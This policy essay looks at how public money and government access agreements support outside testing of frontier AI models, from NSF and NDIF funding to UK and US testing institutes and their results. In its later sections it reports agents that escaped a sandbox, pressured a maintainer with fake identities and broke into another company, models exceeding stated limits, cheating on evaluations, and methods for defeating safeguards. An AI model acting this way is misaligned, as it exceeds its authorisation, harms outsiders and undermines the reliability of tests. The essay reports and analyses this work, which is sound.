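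Most of the money for staff comes through ordinary research grants. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* gives an older estimate of how much of this money went to safety, based on NSF's computing grants in fiscal years 2018 to 2022. The analysts searched NSF's database for words related to AI, which returned about 1,000 grants a year. They drew 100 at random from each year, read the titles and abstracts, and sorted the grants by main aim. Grants for "trustworthy AI", meaning work on interpretability, robustness, fairness or privacy, received roughly 10% to 15% of the AI money each year, or about 18% over the whole period if grants with trustworthy AI as a secondary aim are included. Robustness, the category that included safety, received about 6%.

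The analysts rightly ask readers to treat these numbers cautiously. They discarded grants that turned out to have nothing to do with AI, so each year's estimate is based on fewer than 100 grants. If 60 remained and 12% of them concerned trustworthy AI, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points, enough to hide a large change from one year to the next. The analysts also classed grants for university computing clusters as work on AI capabilities, so a whole grant would count as capabilities even if half the jobs on its cluster were safety tests. A new method for keeping training data private counts as trustworthy AI, even though it may never reveal an overlooked harm.

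The estimate ends before NAIRR opened. Allen and Taufer give more recent figures for NSF grants of all kinds. In the 2025 fiscal year, NSF's total funding held steady, but it made about 20% fewer new grants, and the share of proposals it funded fell from 26% to 19%. This raised the average number of proposals a researcher had to write to win one grant from about four to more than five. NAIRR's three-page requests take far less time to write, but even free computing goes mainly to people who already have a lot of support. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive universities made up about 71% of the users of NSF's shared national computers and used roughly three-quarters of the computing time.

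### The National Deep Inference Fabric

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) uses public money to let outside researchers examine and change the internal calculations of large models that run on somebody else's chips. Northeastern University developed it with an NSF award and in partnership with a supercomputing centre at the University of Illinois, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*.

To use NDIF, a researcher installs a free program called NNsight and registers for a free access key. The researcher writes an experiment on an ordinary laptop. Instead of running it there, NNsight records the steps as a graph (a list of operations and the connections between them) and sends the graph to NDIF, where the model is already loaded. NDIF runs the model, carries out the researcher's operations at the chosen points in the calculation, and returns only the results the researcher asked to save.

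In a small example from *NNsight and NDIF*, Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, the words "The truth is the" and set three of its neurons (single values in its internal calculation) to 10. This made the model produce "lie" instead of "truth". Someone using the model through a normal chatbot would see only the words it produced. A tester who can see the neurons might find the ones behind a dangerous behaviour and then search for other inputs that activate them, including inputs nobody had thought to test.

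Sharing a model saves a great deal of hardware. The largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, so it needs at least 11 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. If 20 researchers each loaded their own copy, they would need at least 220 chips. NDIF lets them all share one copy and applies each researcher's changes only to that researcher's experiment.

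NDIF covers only open-weight models, so researchers cannot use it to look inside GPT-4 or Claude. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists the 405-billion-parameter Llama, a smaller language model from OpenAI, an older one called GPT-J and an image generator. Researchers can also request other models, including checkpoints, or copies saved partway through training. Comparing a series of these could show when a worrying ability first appears. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues believe that companies could offer the same kind of access without giving away their weights, and urge them to do so. Until a company agrees, NDIF's users are studying models well behind the strongest ones.

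Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also reviewed 184 papers on interpretability to show why a service like theirs was needed. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where guessing would score 25%, although much better open-weight models were available by then. They suspect researchers used weaker models because large ones were too hard to run. But researchers may also choose small models because they are easier to understand, and access to NDIF would not change that choice.

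### Did the results depend on public computing?

Public money paid for much of NDIF, though private donors such as Open Philanthropy also supported the work. Most of its computing comes from DeltaAI, a cluster at the University of Illinois. But NDIF's software, NNsight, also runs on a researcher's own computer, so experiments that use it do not necessarily need NDIF's machines. The 8-billion-parameter Llama takes up about 16 gigabytes and fits on a desktop chip that Khandelwal and colleagues priced at $1,300 in 2024, so almost any computer science department could have run the experiment with "truth" and "lie".

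The largest Llama, however, needs eleven data-centre chips. At the $19,000 each that Khandelwal and colleagues give, these would cost $209,000, not counting the rest of the machine or the staff to run it. Only a few rich universities could pay for that. Public computing probably made experiments on models of this size possible for many users, unless a private donor would have paid for a similar service. Anthropic had already built a comparable tool for its own staff, so the idea did not have to come from the state.

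NDIF advertises more than 1,000 research citations and users at more than 100 universities and laboratories. These totals do not separate experiments on NDIF's machines from those that people ran on their own computers with NNsight, or show how many experiments uncovered a risk.

It is harder to judge whether the NAIRR project on making AI coding assistants insert malicious code depended on the programme's support. NSF reports that the researchers, at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, uncovered a new security risk, and that for many NAIRR teams the work would otherwise have been "difficult or impossible". But NSF runs the programme, and it offers no comparison with teams that did not receive NAIRR resources.

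Whether the project needed NAIRR depends largely on how many GPU hours it used, which NSF does not mention in its account. Renting 2,000 hours at $2 an hour would have cost about $4,000, which many departments could afford. If the project used 200,000 hours, the cost would have been $400,000, and it might well never have happened without NAIRR.

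## How governments get access to company models for testing

Public computing doesn't give anyone access to closed models, so a government that wants to test the strongest models has to get access from the companies. The United States and Britain have mostly done this through voluntary agreements. Anthropic's agreement with the American centre, which dates from August 2024, is a useful example because its history has been more eventful than most.

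### From signature to report

Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding with the centre, which was then the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the centre would get access to each company's major new models before and after their public release. The centre and the companies would study how to measure the models' abilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. The centre also planned to suggest safety improvements, working closely with its British counterpart. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, describes the memoranda as not legally binding, so either company could have stopped supplying models without breaking the law.

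The centre later renegotiated both agreements to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*, which covered the three agreements of May 2026. In 2024 NIST looked forward to "exploratory research" across "a range of risk areas", but in 2026 it wrote mainly about national security and international competition in AI. That focus leaves testers less time to follow up other problems, such as an odd answer about a medicine.

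Before a test, the company has to decide which version of the model to hand over. The version customers use is trained to refuse dangerous requests, and separate programs may block a request or an answer. NIST reports that developers frequently give the centre versions with these safeguards reduced or removed. Suppose a model could complete 60% of a set of hacking tasks but refuses nine requests in ten. A tester with the ordinary version would record a success rate of 6%. That is a fair estimate of what a casual user could do, but a criminal who found a way round the refusals would succeed 60% of the time. The government needs both numbers, and the easiest way to get the higher one is to test a version that doesn't refuse.

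For many everyday harms, though, the ordinary version is the right one to test. A model that drafts medical notes in a clinic runs with its safeguards in place, and those safeguards may cause the harm. For example, the model might leave out a symptom because it has learned to avoid a sensitive subject.

A version without safeguards is also riskier to share, because anyone who stole it could use it for anything. Companies therefore don't give all evaluators the same access. *Model access for third parties*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit evaluator, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual restrictions. Apollo Research, another evaluator, could use Anthropic's Fable only with strict filters on requests about AI research. The post also quotes the European Union's code of practice, whose signatories promise evaluators "adequate access". This includes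 access to the version with the fewest safety measures, but only "as appropriate", which gives companies wide discretion to refuse.

Evaluators from across the US government may take part in a test. They also give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies who work on AI and national security. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, so a weapons specialist can ask questions that draw on secret knowledge. Because the taskforce focuses on national security, it has no obvious place for specialists in medicine, schools or consumer fraud.

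NIST describes the agreements as driving "voluntary product improvements", so after a test the company may repair the model, delay it or release it unchanged. Companies do have reasons to act on the results. In Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*, Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said that testing helps the company stay ahead of risks that can emerge after release, such as AI-driven cyberattacks. A company that signs for that reason will probably fix a serious flaw if the repair is easy, but it is less certain to do so if the repair means a month's delay while a competitor releases its own model.

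The public may never see the findings. AISI published its results on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it, and The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that security experts cited them widely. The American centre used to publish reports on how safely some systems performed but stopped, and members of Congress began asking why in August 2026, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

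Even in Britain, it can be hard to learn which models the institute has tested. Kanishka Narayan, now Britain's minister for AI, would not tell an MP whether AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, saying that the government does not give "a running commentary" on such tests (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). If AISI publishes nothing about a model, an outsider can't tell whether its staff found no problem or never had the model.

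Outsiders can't check the American terms either, because NIST published short announcements of the agreements rather than the signed texts. The announcements leave out how many days before release a company must deliver a model, whether it can object to a report, and how either side can withdraw. Most of what is public about AISI's arrangements comes from descriptions by ministers, officials and the companies. Microsoft, for example, announced an agreement with AISI similar to its American one.

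### Money, staff and legal powers

Associated Press reports that the American centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's annual budget, which would put AISI's budget at about $80 million. The Star reports that AISI has total backing of £360 million, or about $480 million, but doesn't state the period. That would last six years at $80 million a year. These are journalists' round figures, so the true ratio could be somewhat higher or lower.

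AISI has over a hundred technical experts, according to *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). The Associated Press describes the American centre as tiny and reports that it has lost staff. If each expert costs $250,000 a year, including office space and administration, the centre's $10 million budget would pay for 40 people and no computing. At $2 per GPU hour, the earlier test of 30,000 eight-hour agent runs would cost $480,000, or about 5% of that budget. Testing a closed model on the company's own chips saves the centre money but lets the company influence how many runs the testers can do. AISI can also use its share of AIRR for models it can run itself.

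By August 2026, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the American centre more money and support. OpenAI could have sound commercial reasons for this. A well-staffed centre would finish testing OpenAI's models sooner, and OpenAI would lose fewer customers while waiting if every competitor had to wait for the same tests.

A better argument for the money is that AI agents are expensive to check properly. Sayash Kapoor, an incoming assistant professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Associated Press that there is no standard process for testing how safely agents act, even when they only book a flight. Older tests check whether the agent booked the right flight, but somebody has to examine every step to find out whether it made a serious mistake along the way. If an agent takes 200 steps and a person needs ten seconds to read each, one run takes 33 minutes to read, and a thousand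 runs would take one person about 14 working weeks. Other AI systems can do some of this reading, but people still have to check how much those systems miss.

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) argues that people should not accept high-stakes AI outputs on "institutional faith" without verifiable evidence. Someone has to pay for that evidence. The leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have promoted private evaluation firms, but a company can limit what such a firm sees or stop using it. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked the Associated Press what role government testing has if companies are also supposed to test their own models and hire outsiders. Public funding partly answers his question, because a company can't cut a government tester's budget, though it can still withhold its models.

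Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also relies on voluntary agreements for access to models, according to the Indian Express. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government planned to give AISI powers in law. The minister Feryal Clark replied, in a written answer titled "AI Security Institute", that expert regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. That approach suits a hospital's diagnostic software, which a medical regulator can inspect, but it does less to help a tester who wants to examine a general model months before any hospital buys it.

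MPs returned to the question after OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough or whether he was considering new legal requirements (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). In his speech that October, Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary". He compared the present with 1833, when Britain created a factory inspectorate of four people because earlier laws had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. Those inspectors had a legal right to enter mills, while AISI, which has many more experts, still needs a company's permission to test its models.

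### How voluntary the American system is

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) explains that the government could have access for up to 30 days before release, and that the order disclaimed any licensing requirement. Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (2026) reported on 4 August, citing an unnamed White House official, that officials had completed the framework by its deadline. The framework's tests measure how well a model can carry out cyberattacks.

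The administration has not published the framework. In early November it was still refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Outsiders therefore don't know what result would worry officials or how officials would respond.

Thirty days is long enough for a lot of automated testing. Finishing the 30,000 eight-hour agent runs in that time would take about 333 chips running continuously. But thirty days is far too short to observe harms that develop over months of use, and tests of hacking would miss most of those harms anyway.

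Ten days after the order, the government used a stronger tool on Anthropic: export controls, which limit what companies may supply to foreigners. Anthropic had just released Fable 5 to the public, with safeguards against misuse for hacking, along with the more restricted Mythos 5. The Commerce Department required it to block both models for foreign nationals anywhere in the world. Anthropic blocked them for all customers, saying this was the only way to be sure of complying, according to SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. Anthropic said the government was worried about a method for getting round Fable's safeguards, but that the method worked only in narrow circumstances and revealed nothing that other models couldn't already do.

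More than 100 people in the cybersecurity industry signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restriction. They argued that it would hurt defenders more than attackers, since comparable models were available elsewhere, some from China. They also asked for rules based on scientific evidence, a democratic process and transparent enforcement. Many signers had an interest in the outcome because they ran companies or security teams that could use these models. Still, an unpublished framework falls short of what they asked for.

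A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI had used early access to both Mythos and Fable to identify risks in advance, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Despite this testing by a UK government body, another government intervened within days of the models' release. Testers can estimate how well a model hacks, but officials have to decide what level of hacking ability is acceptable.

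Anthropic restored the models on 1 July. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* describes a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that reportedly recorded Anthropic's promises to look for and fix security risks in the models, work with the government on future releases and report malicious activity. Anthropic reportedly made these promises while the government was keeping two of its products off the market, whereas it had signed its 2024 memorandum under no such pressure.

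OpenAI had meanwhile agreed to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this arrangement was "not our preferred long term model", according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). An unnamed source told Axios that OpenAI had begun working with the administration on the release before the action against Anthropic. If so, fear of the same treatment can't fully explain OpenAI's agreement, although it may have made the company more willing to wait.

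The threat of a shutdown can make a voluntary test almost compulsory, even if officials never mention it. In the earlier example, a month's delay cost a developer $15 million in sales. If refusing the test carries a 10% chance of a shutdown that would cost $300 million, the expected loss from refusing is $30 million, so the developer will agree to wait even if it thinks the test is useless. Lawfare describes the arrangement as a licensing system in practice. That seems about right, although developers, unlike applicants for an ordinary licence, cannot read the rules.

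This pressure makes companies more likely to hand over their models, which helps the search for unexpected harms. But it could also make them less open about strange results, because Anthropic lost three weeks of business over a flaw it considered minor. An engineer who notices something odd may hesitate to tell officials who could stop the release.

The accord that six companies signed with the White House in September is voluntary too. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it also provides for oversight by company boards. Trump called for "tremendous self-policing", but the Associated Press found in November that his administration had not explained how it would monitor the results.

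### The dispute over British access

Until September 2026, voluntary access had worked well for AISI. In April it was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing. It received Fable before the model's release in June, and it tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shortly before its release.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without giving it to AISI. It was the first Anthropic model that AISI had not received before release, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, then wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee about the matter. He said that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

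The European Union missed it too. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had only just received the older Mythos 5, more than three months after Anthropic first signalled it would provide access. The two sides had spent the summer negotiating what kind of access ENISA would get, and the American export restrictions had slowed the talks, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

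Anthropic's reason for withholding Mythos 5.1 is unclear. Unnamed British officials cited by the Financial Times saw signs of a protectionist shift among American technology companies. Reports later that month suggested the pressure came from the White House.

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from British testers until the US government had tested them. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director made the request, with the stated aim of securing American systems before sharing the models with allies.

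Politico's report of the White House request relied on an unnamed senior administration official and an unnamed person familiar with the matter, according to Reuters in CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. An unnamed British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. These three sources, at least one from each government, are fairly good evidence that the request was real. The evidence that AISI missed the three models of 22 September is weaker. Neither company had replied to questions when ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* appeared.

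The American official told Politico that this had been the policy for "every new frontier model". AISI's early test of GPT-6 Astra fits that claim only if American staff finished with the model early enough to leave AISI time before its release. For example, if a company completes a model 30 days before release and American staff have sole access for the first 25, AISI has five days.

On 12 October Narayan announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. He credited talks at the United Nations and a meeting of AI developers that King Charles had hosted in Scotland. A Bloomberg story carried by NDTV Profit described the announcement as the reversal of an American policy. But in the passage quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Narayan spoke of working to "retain" access, and The Indian Express noted that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access.

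| Model | Developer | Did AISI have it before release? | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos and Fable | Anthropic | Yes | A minister, in Parliament |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Yes | AISI's director, in a letter |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | No | AISI's director, in a letter |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Probably not | Press reports based on unnamed sources |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | Probably not | Press reports based on unnamed sources |
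| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Yes | Narayan, in a speech |

Narayan named only one model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, while the September reports had been about Anthropic and OpenAI. His speech is good evidence that AISI had access to one important new model, but not that it had caught up on the models it had missed. When asked whether the arrangement would last, he told reporters that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be realistic about that.

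A second government tester can find flaws that the first one misses. If each body independently had a 50% chance of noticing a flaw, at least one of them would notice it 75% of the time. The real gain is probably smaller, because the American and British bodies have worked closely together and may miss the same flaws. The American centre no longer publishes reports, so the public would also lose a source of results if AISI lost access. AISI's far larger budget did not protect its access, because the money pays for staff and chips, while companies own the models.

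### The independence of the American centre

The American centre's position became less secure during 2026. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST, the centre's parent agency, has also been its acting director.

Two former government officials told the Associated Press, on condition of anonymity, that officials at the centre were recently asked to report informally to an office of the White House. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) is the same Associated Press story, not independent confirmation. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. The evidence for the changes of director and the halt in publication does not depend on the two former officials. In August, members of Congress had already begun asking about the halt, so if the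 new reporting line is recent, it probably didn't cause the halt.

Critics fear that political staff could alter or play down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts. White House officials have held up some releases and allowed others, so they might also make findings harsher for a company they are quarrelling with and milder for one they favour. No public evidence shows that they have changed any finding, but without published reports there is very little to check.

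Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice is more concerned about what the centre will neglect. Trump has put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. Toh argues that treating model safety as a national security matter favours secrecy and overshadows harms to consumers, privacy and civil rights. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, calls this process "securitisation": officials present a problem as a threat to the nation's existence, which justifies exceptional measures and leaves decisions to a smaller group of people. RUSI sees signs of it in Britain too, where AISI replaced "safety" with "security" in its name. A small group with secret knowledge may be very good at spotting when a model could help with a weapon, but it is less likely to hear from the clinic where a symptom is missing from the notes.

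Other people see advantages in moving the centre closer to the president. A body with $10 million a year, no permanent director and no legal powers is easy to ignore. If the White House listens to the centre's staff, companies will take their requests more seriously, and the centre might get a larger budget. Events in June gave some support to this view, since Anthropic and OpenAI both changed their releases when senior officials asked. But the staff's influence would depend on the White House, and they could lose it whenever a finding was unwelcome.

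British MPs have also had difficulties with oversight. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained that AISI took almost two months to answer his committee's request for a meeting, then offered a date when members would be away. Onwurah objected that Matt Clifford had taken a global lobbying role with Anthropic while still chairing the public research funder ARIA. She called this "a clear conflict of interest". ARIA funds AI research but does not run AISI.

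Congress could protect the American centre's findings by requiring it to publish a summary on a fixed date, perhaps 90 days after a model's release, leaving out anything that would help an attacker. This would not require Congress to settle who the centre's director reports to, and officials could still choose what to test.

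## What publicly backed tests have found

Many of the results that the British and American testing bodies have published since 2025 are about hacking. Hacking is one of the easier dangers to measure, because a computer can check whether an attack worked. Both bodies also put much of their effort into national security. AISI has also helped run experiments with thousands of people, and NIST has studied what happens when ordinary users ask AI applications for help.

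### British tests of hacking

In April 2026 AISI tested Mythos Preview, an early version of Anthropic's Mythos, on puzzles in which a model has to break into a computer system and retrieve hidden data. Before April 2025, no model could solve the puzzles that AISI rates as expert level. Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

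AISI also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates a person would need 20 hours to complete. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, and did so in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 10% to 60%. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a newer version of the model finished in six of ten attempts a month later, but chance could easily explain a difference of that size. The newer version's three successes on a second network, which no model had completed before, are better evidence that it had improved.

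The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones because nobody was defending them and models were not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, but that the tests did not show what it could do against strong defences.

The amount of computing also affected the result. AISI let each attempt use up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and the model was still improving at that limit. AISI later found that raising such limits changes both how capable a model appears and how fast the field seems to advance. A testing body that can't afford long runs will therefore underestimate a known danger. High scores can also mislead, because models sometimes cheat. In July 2026 AISI reported finding models cheating in all of its evaluations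 of hacking ability.

AISI underestimated how quickly models' hacking ability would improve. In November 2025 it estimated that this ability was doubling every eight months, and by February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than even the faster trend predicted, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. The danger was familiar but larger than expected, which AISI could detect because it had been running comparable tests for years.

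There is little sign that the April test changed how Anthropic handled the model. Anthropic had already limited Mythos Preview to about 50 companies when AISI published its results, The Decoder reported. AISI had early access, so its private findings might have influenced that decision, but the public record doesn't show that they did. The test was still useful as a check on Anthropic's claims, because the company had a commercial interest in describing its model as unusually powerful.

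AISI also tries to get round the safeguards that stop models from helping criminals. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, found that safeguards were improving but still had weaknesses. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated method that could defeat even the best-defended systems. Companies can act on a finding like this more easily than on a score for hacking ability, because it identifies a specific fault to fix. AISI has worked with Anthropic and OpenAI on such problems.

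### American tests of Chinese models

The American centre's main public evaluations of 2025 and 2026 concern Chinese models. In 2025 it found that models from the developer DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. The centre also measured how often models repeated the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, a risk unrelated to hacking or weapons.

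The centre tested DeepSeek V4 with nine sets of questions in five subjects, including two sets that it knew the model had not seen. NIST reports that the model was about eight months behind the leading American ones. AISI measured only hacking, and put the gap at four to seven months for DeepSeek V4 and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2. Both estimates help a government judge how soon anyone will be able to download a model with a dangerous ability. They are less useful for judging whether the models might cause harm in a way nobody has considered.

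The two institutes jointly assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published their results on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's release and four days before Moonshot planned to let anyone download it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes two tests. On the Last Ones network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts, while the best American models averaged step 28.5.

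In the other test, ExploitBench, a model has to build a working attack from each of 41 real flaws in software that the Chrome browser uses. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so for an average of 20 flaws. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards to compare ability alone.

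ExploitBench soon became too easy. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the model's abilities and risks. OpenAI suspects that the score is too high because the model may have learned about old flaws in training. In one case Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, remembered a different one and used that instead. OpenAI wrote a new version of the test with flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. A public testing body also has to keep paying for new tests, or its results will stop distinguishing between strong models.

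### One finding in detail

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test computer through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. An AI agent trying to solve a hacking exercise on a simulated network had reached the real internet and tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It used invented identities to pressure the person who had to approve the change. That person refused, and AISI found no evidence of lasting harm (*Incident Report*, 2026).

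The partnership gave AISI access as a trusted tester, so it could switch off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. A university with an ordinary account could not have done this. AISI also deliberately gave the agents access to the internet, and it accepts that these choices partly enabled the behaviour.

AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, and agents went beyond their task in ten of those runs. This happened in nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%) and one of the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%). These percentages are not reliable rates, because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages with instructions for others, and later agents found and used them.

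Running the exercise many times made AISI more likely to see the most serious attack. If the attack had a one in 43 chance of occurring in each run, a tester who did only ten runs would have had about a 21% chance of seeing it. The test score would not have revealed the attack, because it recorded only whether the agent solved the exercise. AISI made the discovery because there was a security alert and staff then went through the records of all the runs.

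It is unclear whether this was an unexpected harm in the sense used here, because that depends on what Anthropic's staff had foreseen. AISI had not anticipated behaviour of this severity and had never seen an agent try to manipulate real people. But OpenAI's agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, in the same month, so AISI was not the only organisation to learn that agents could attack outsiders during a test.

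AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert and worked with GitHub, the website that hosted the project, to remove what the agent had left behind. It also began tightening internet access and monitoring tests as they run. It is investigating with Anthropic and OpenAI, but its incident report does not mention any change to either company's models.

Two months later AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out similar unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* says the model sometimes did so even when its instructions stated the task's limits explicitly. By contrast, in a test OpenAI built after the Hugging Face break-in, Astra had never gone beyond its authorised target when facing a hard or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, had done so 48% of the time.

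Both results can be correct, because a model may misbehave in one kind of situation but not in another. OpenAI based its test on its own accident, while AISI's simulations resembled the accident at AISI. Without AISI's test, anyone who read OpenAI's figure would have had too favourable a view of Astra.

It is harder to show that AISI's work changed Astra. OpenAI's system card attributes the company's stricter internal controls to the Hugging Face break-in. MindStudio, a software vendor, reports that Astra took unauthorised actions in 2 of 500 simulated hacking runs, down from 60 of 499 in an earlier configuration. The drop suggests that the configuration matters a great deal, but it is not evidence that an outside tester prompted the change.

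The publicly backed tests probably added only modestly to the general finding that agents can go too far, which OpenAI's accident had already shown. They also added little to the measurement of how well Astra can hack, since OpenAI itself put the model in its highest risk category for hacking and a private firm, Irregular, tested it as well. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concluded that criminals could use the model to pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

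AISI deserves more credit for publishing a detailed account of how Anthropic's model behaved, and for a result on Astra that conflicted with OpenAI's. A private evaluator such as METR might have done the same if it had access to unfiltered models and the freedom to publish. But AISI's test also exposed people to attack without their consent.

### AI against champion debaters

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study of AI persuasion. Five of its eight authors work at AISI, three of them jointly with the University of Oxford. The team ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. They registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

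In the main experiment, people rated their agreement with one of ten British policy proposals on a scale from 0 to 100. They then chatted by text with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues compared the results with those of people who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

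The humans had a fair chance against the AI. The best persuaders could win up to £1,000, and the debaters, who included four world champions, chose the proposals that everyone argued about. In a second experiment, 43 debaters came back after training with the AI that had beaten them. They could see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
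|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | About 16 hours of paid research and 7 of practice | 9.7 | 4.1 |

No individual reliably beat the AI. Among people who had opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans from the different groups.

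The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to a human's speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Developers and regulators could try limiting the length and speed of a chatbot's replies, which might make it less persuasive on political subjects.

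In the last experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as 18 professional canvassers at raising real donations for the charity Save the Children. The canvassers had to work by text, which may not have suited people used to talking. In the political experiments, people gave their second rating straight after the chat, so the results don't show how long the effect lasts. Paid participants may also listen to arguments they would normally ignore.

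Researchers and AI companies had warned about persuasive AI for years, and the study measured the size of the danger. Most of the models, such as ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were on general sale, so the study didn't depend on secret access. Hackenburg and colleagues needed money to pay people. The debaters alone earned about £13,000 for research and £9,000 in bonuses for individual conversations in the first experiment. A university could have run the same study with a large enough grant, although AISI's staff had already done similar work and knew how to organise it.

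### Whether AI helps beginners do dangerous things

Besides hacking by itself, a model might turn a beginner into a competent attacker. Testers can measure this second danger only by giving people tasks with and without AI. AISI paid the research institute RAND to run such a trial. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 157 people into two groups and gave one group AI tools. Both groups attempted three simulated attacks.

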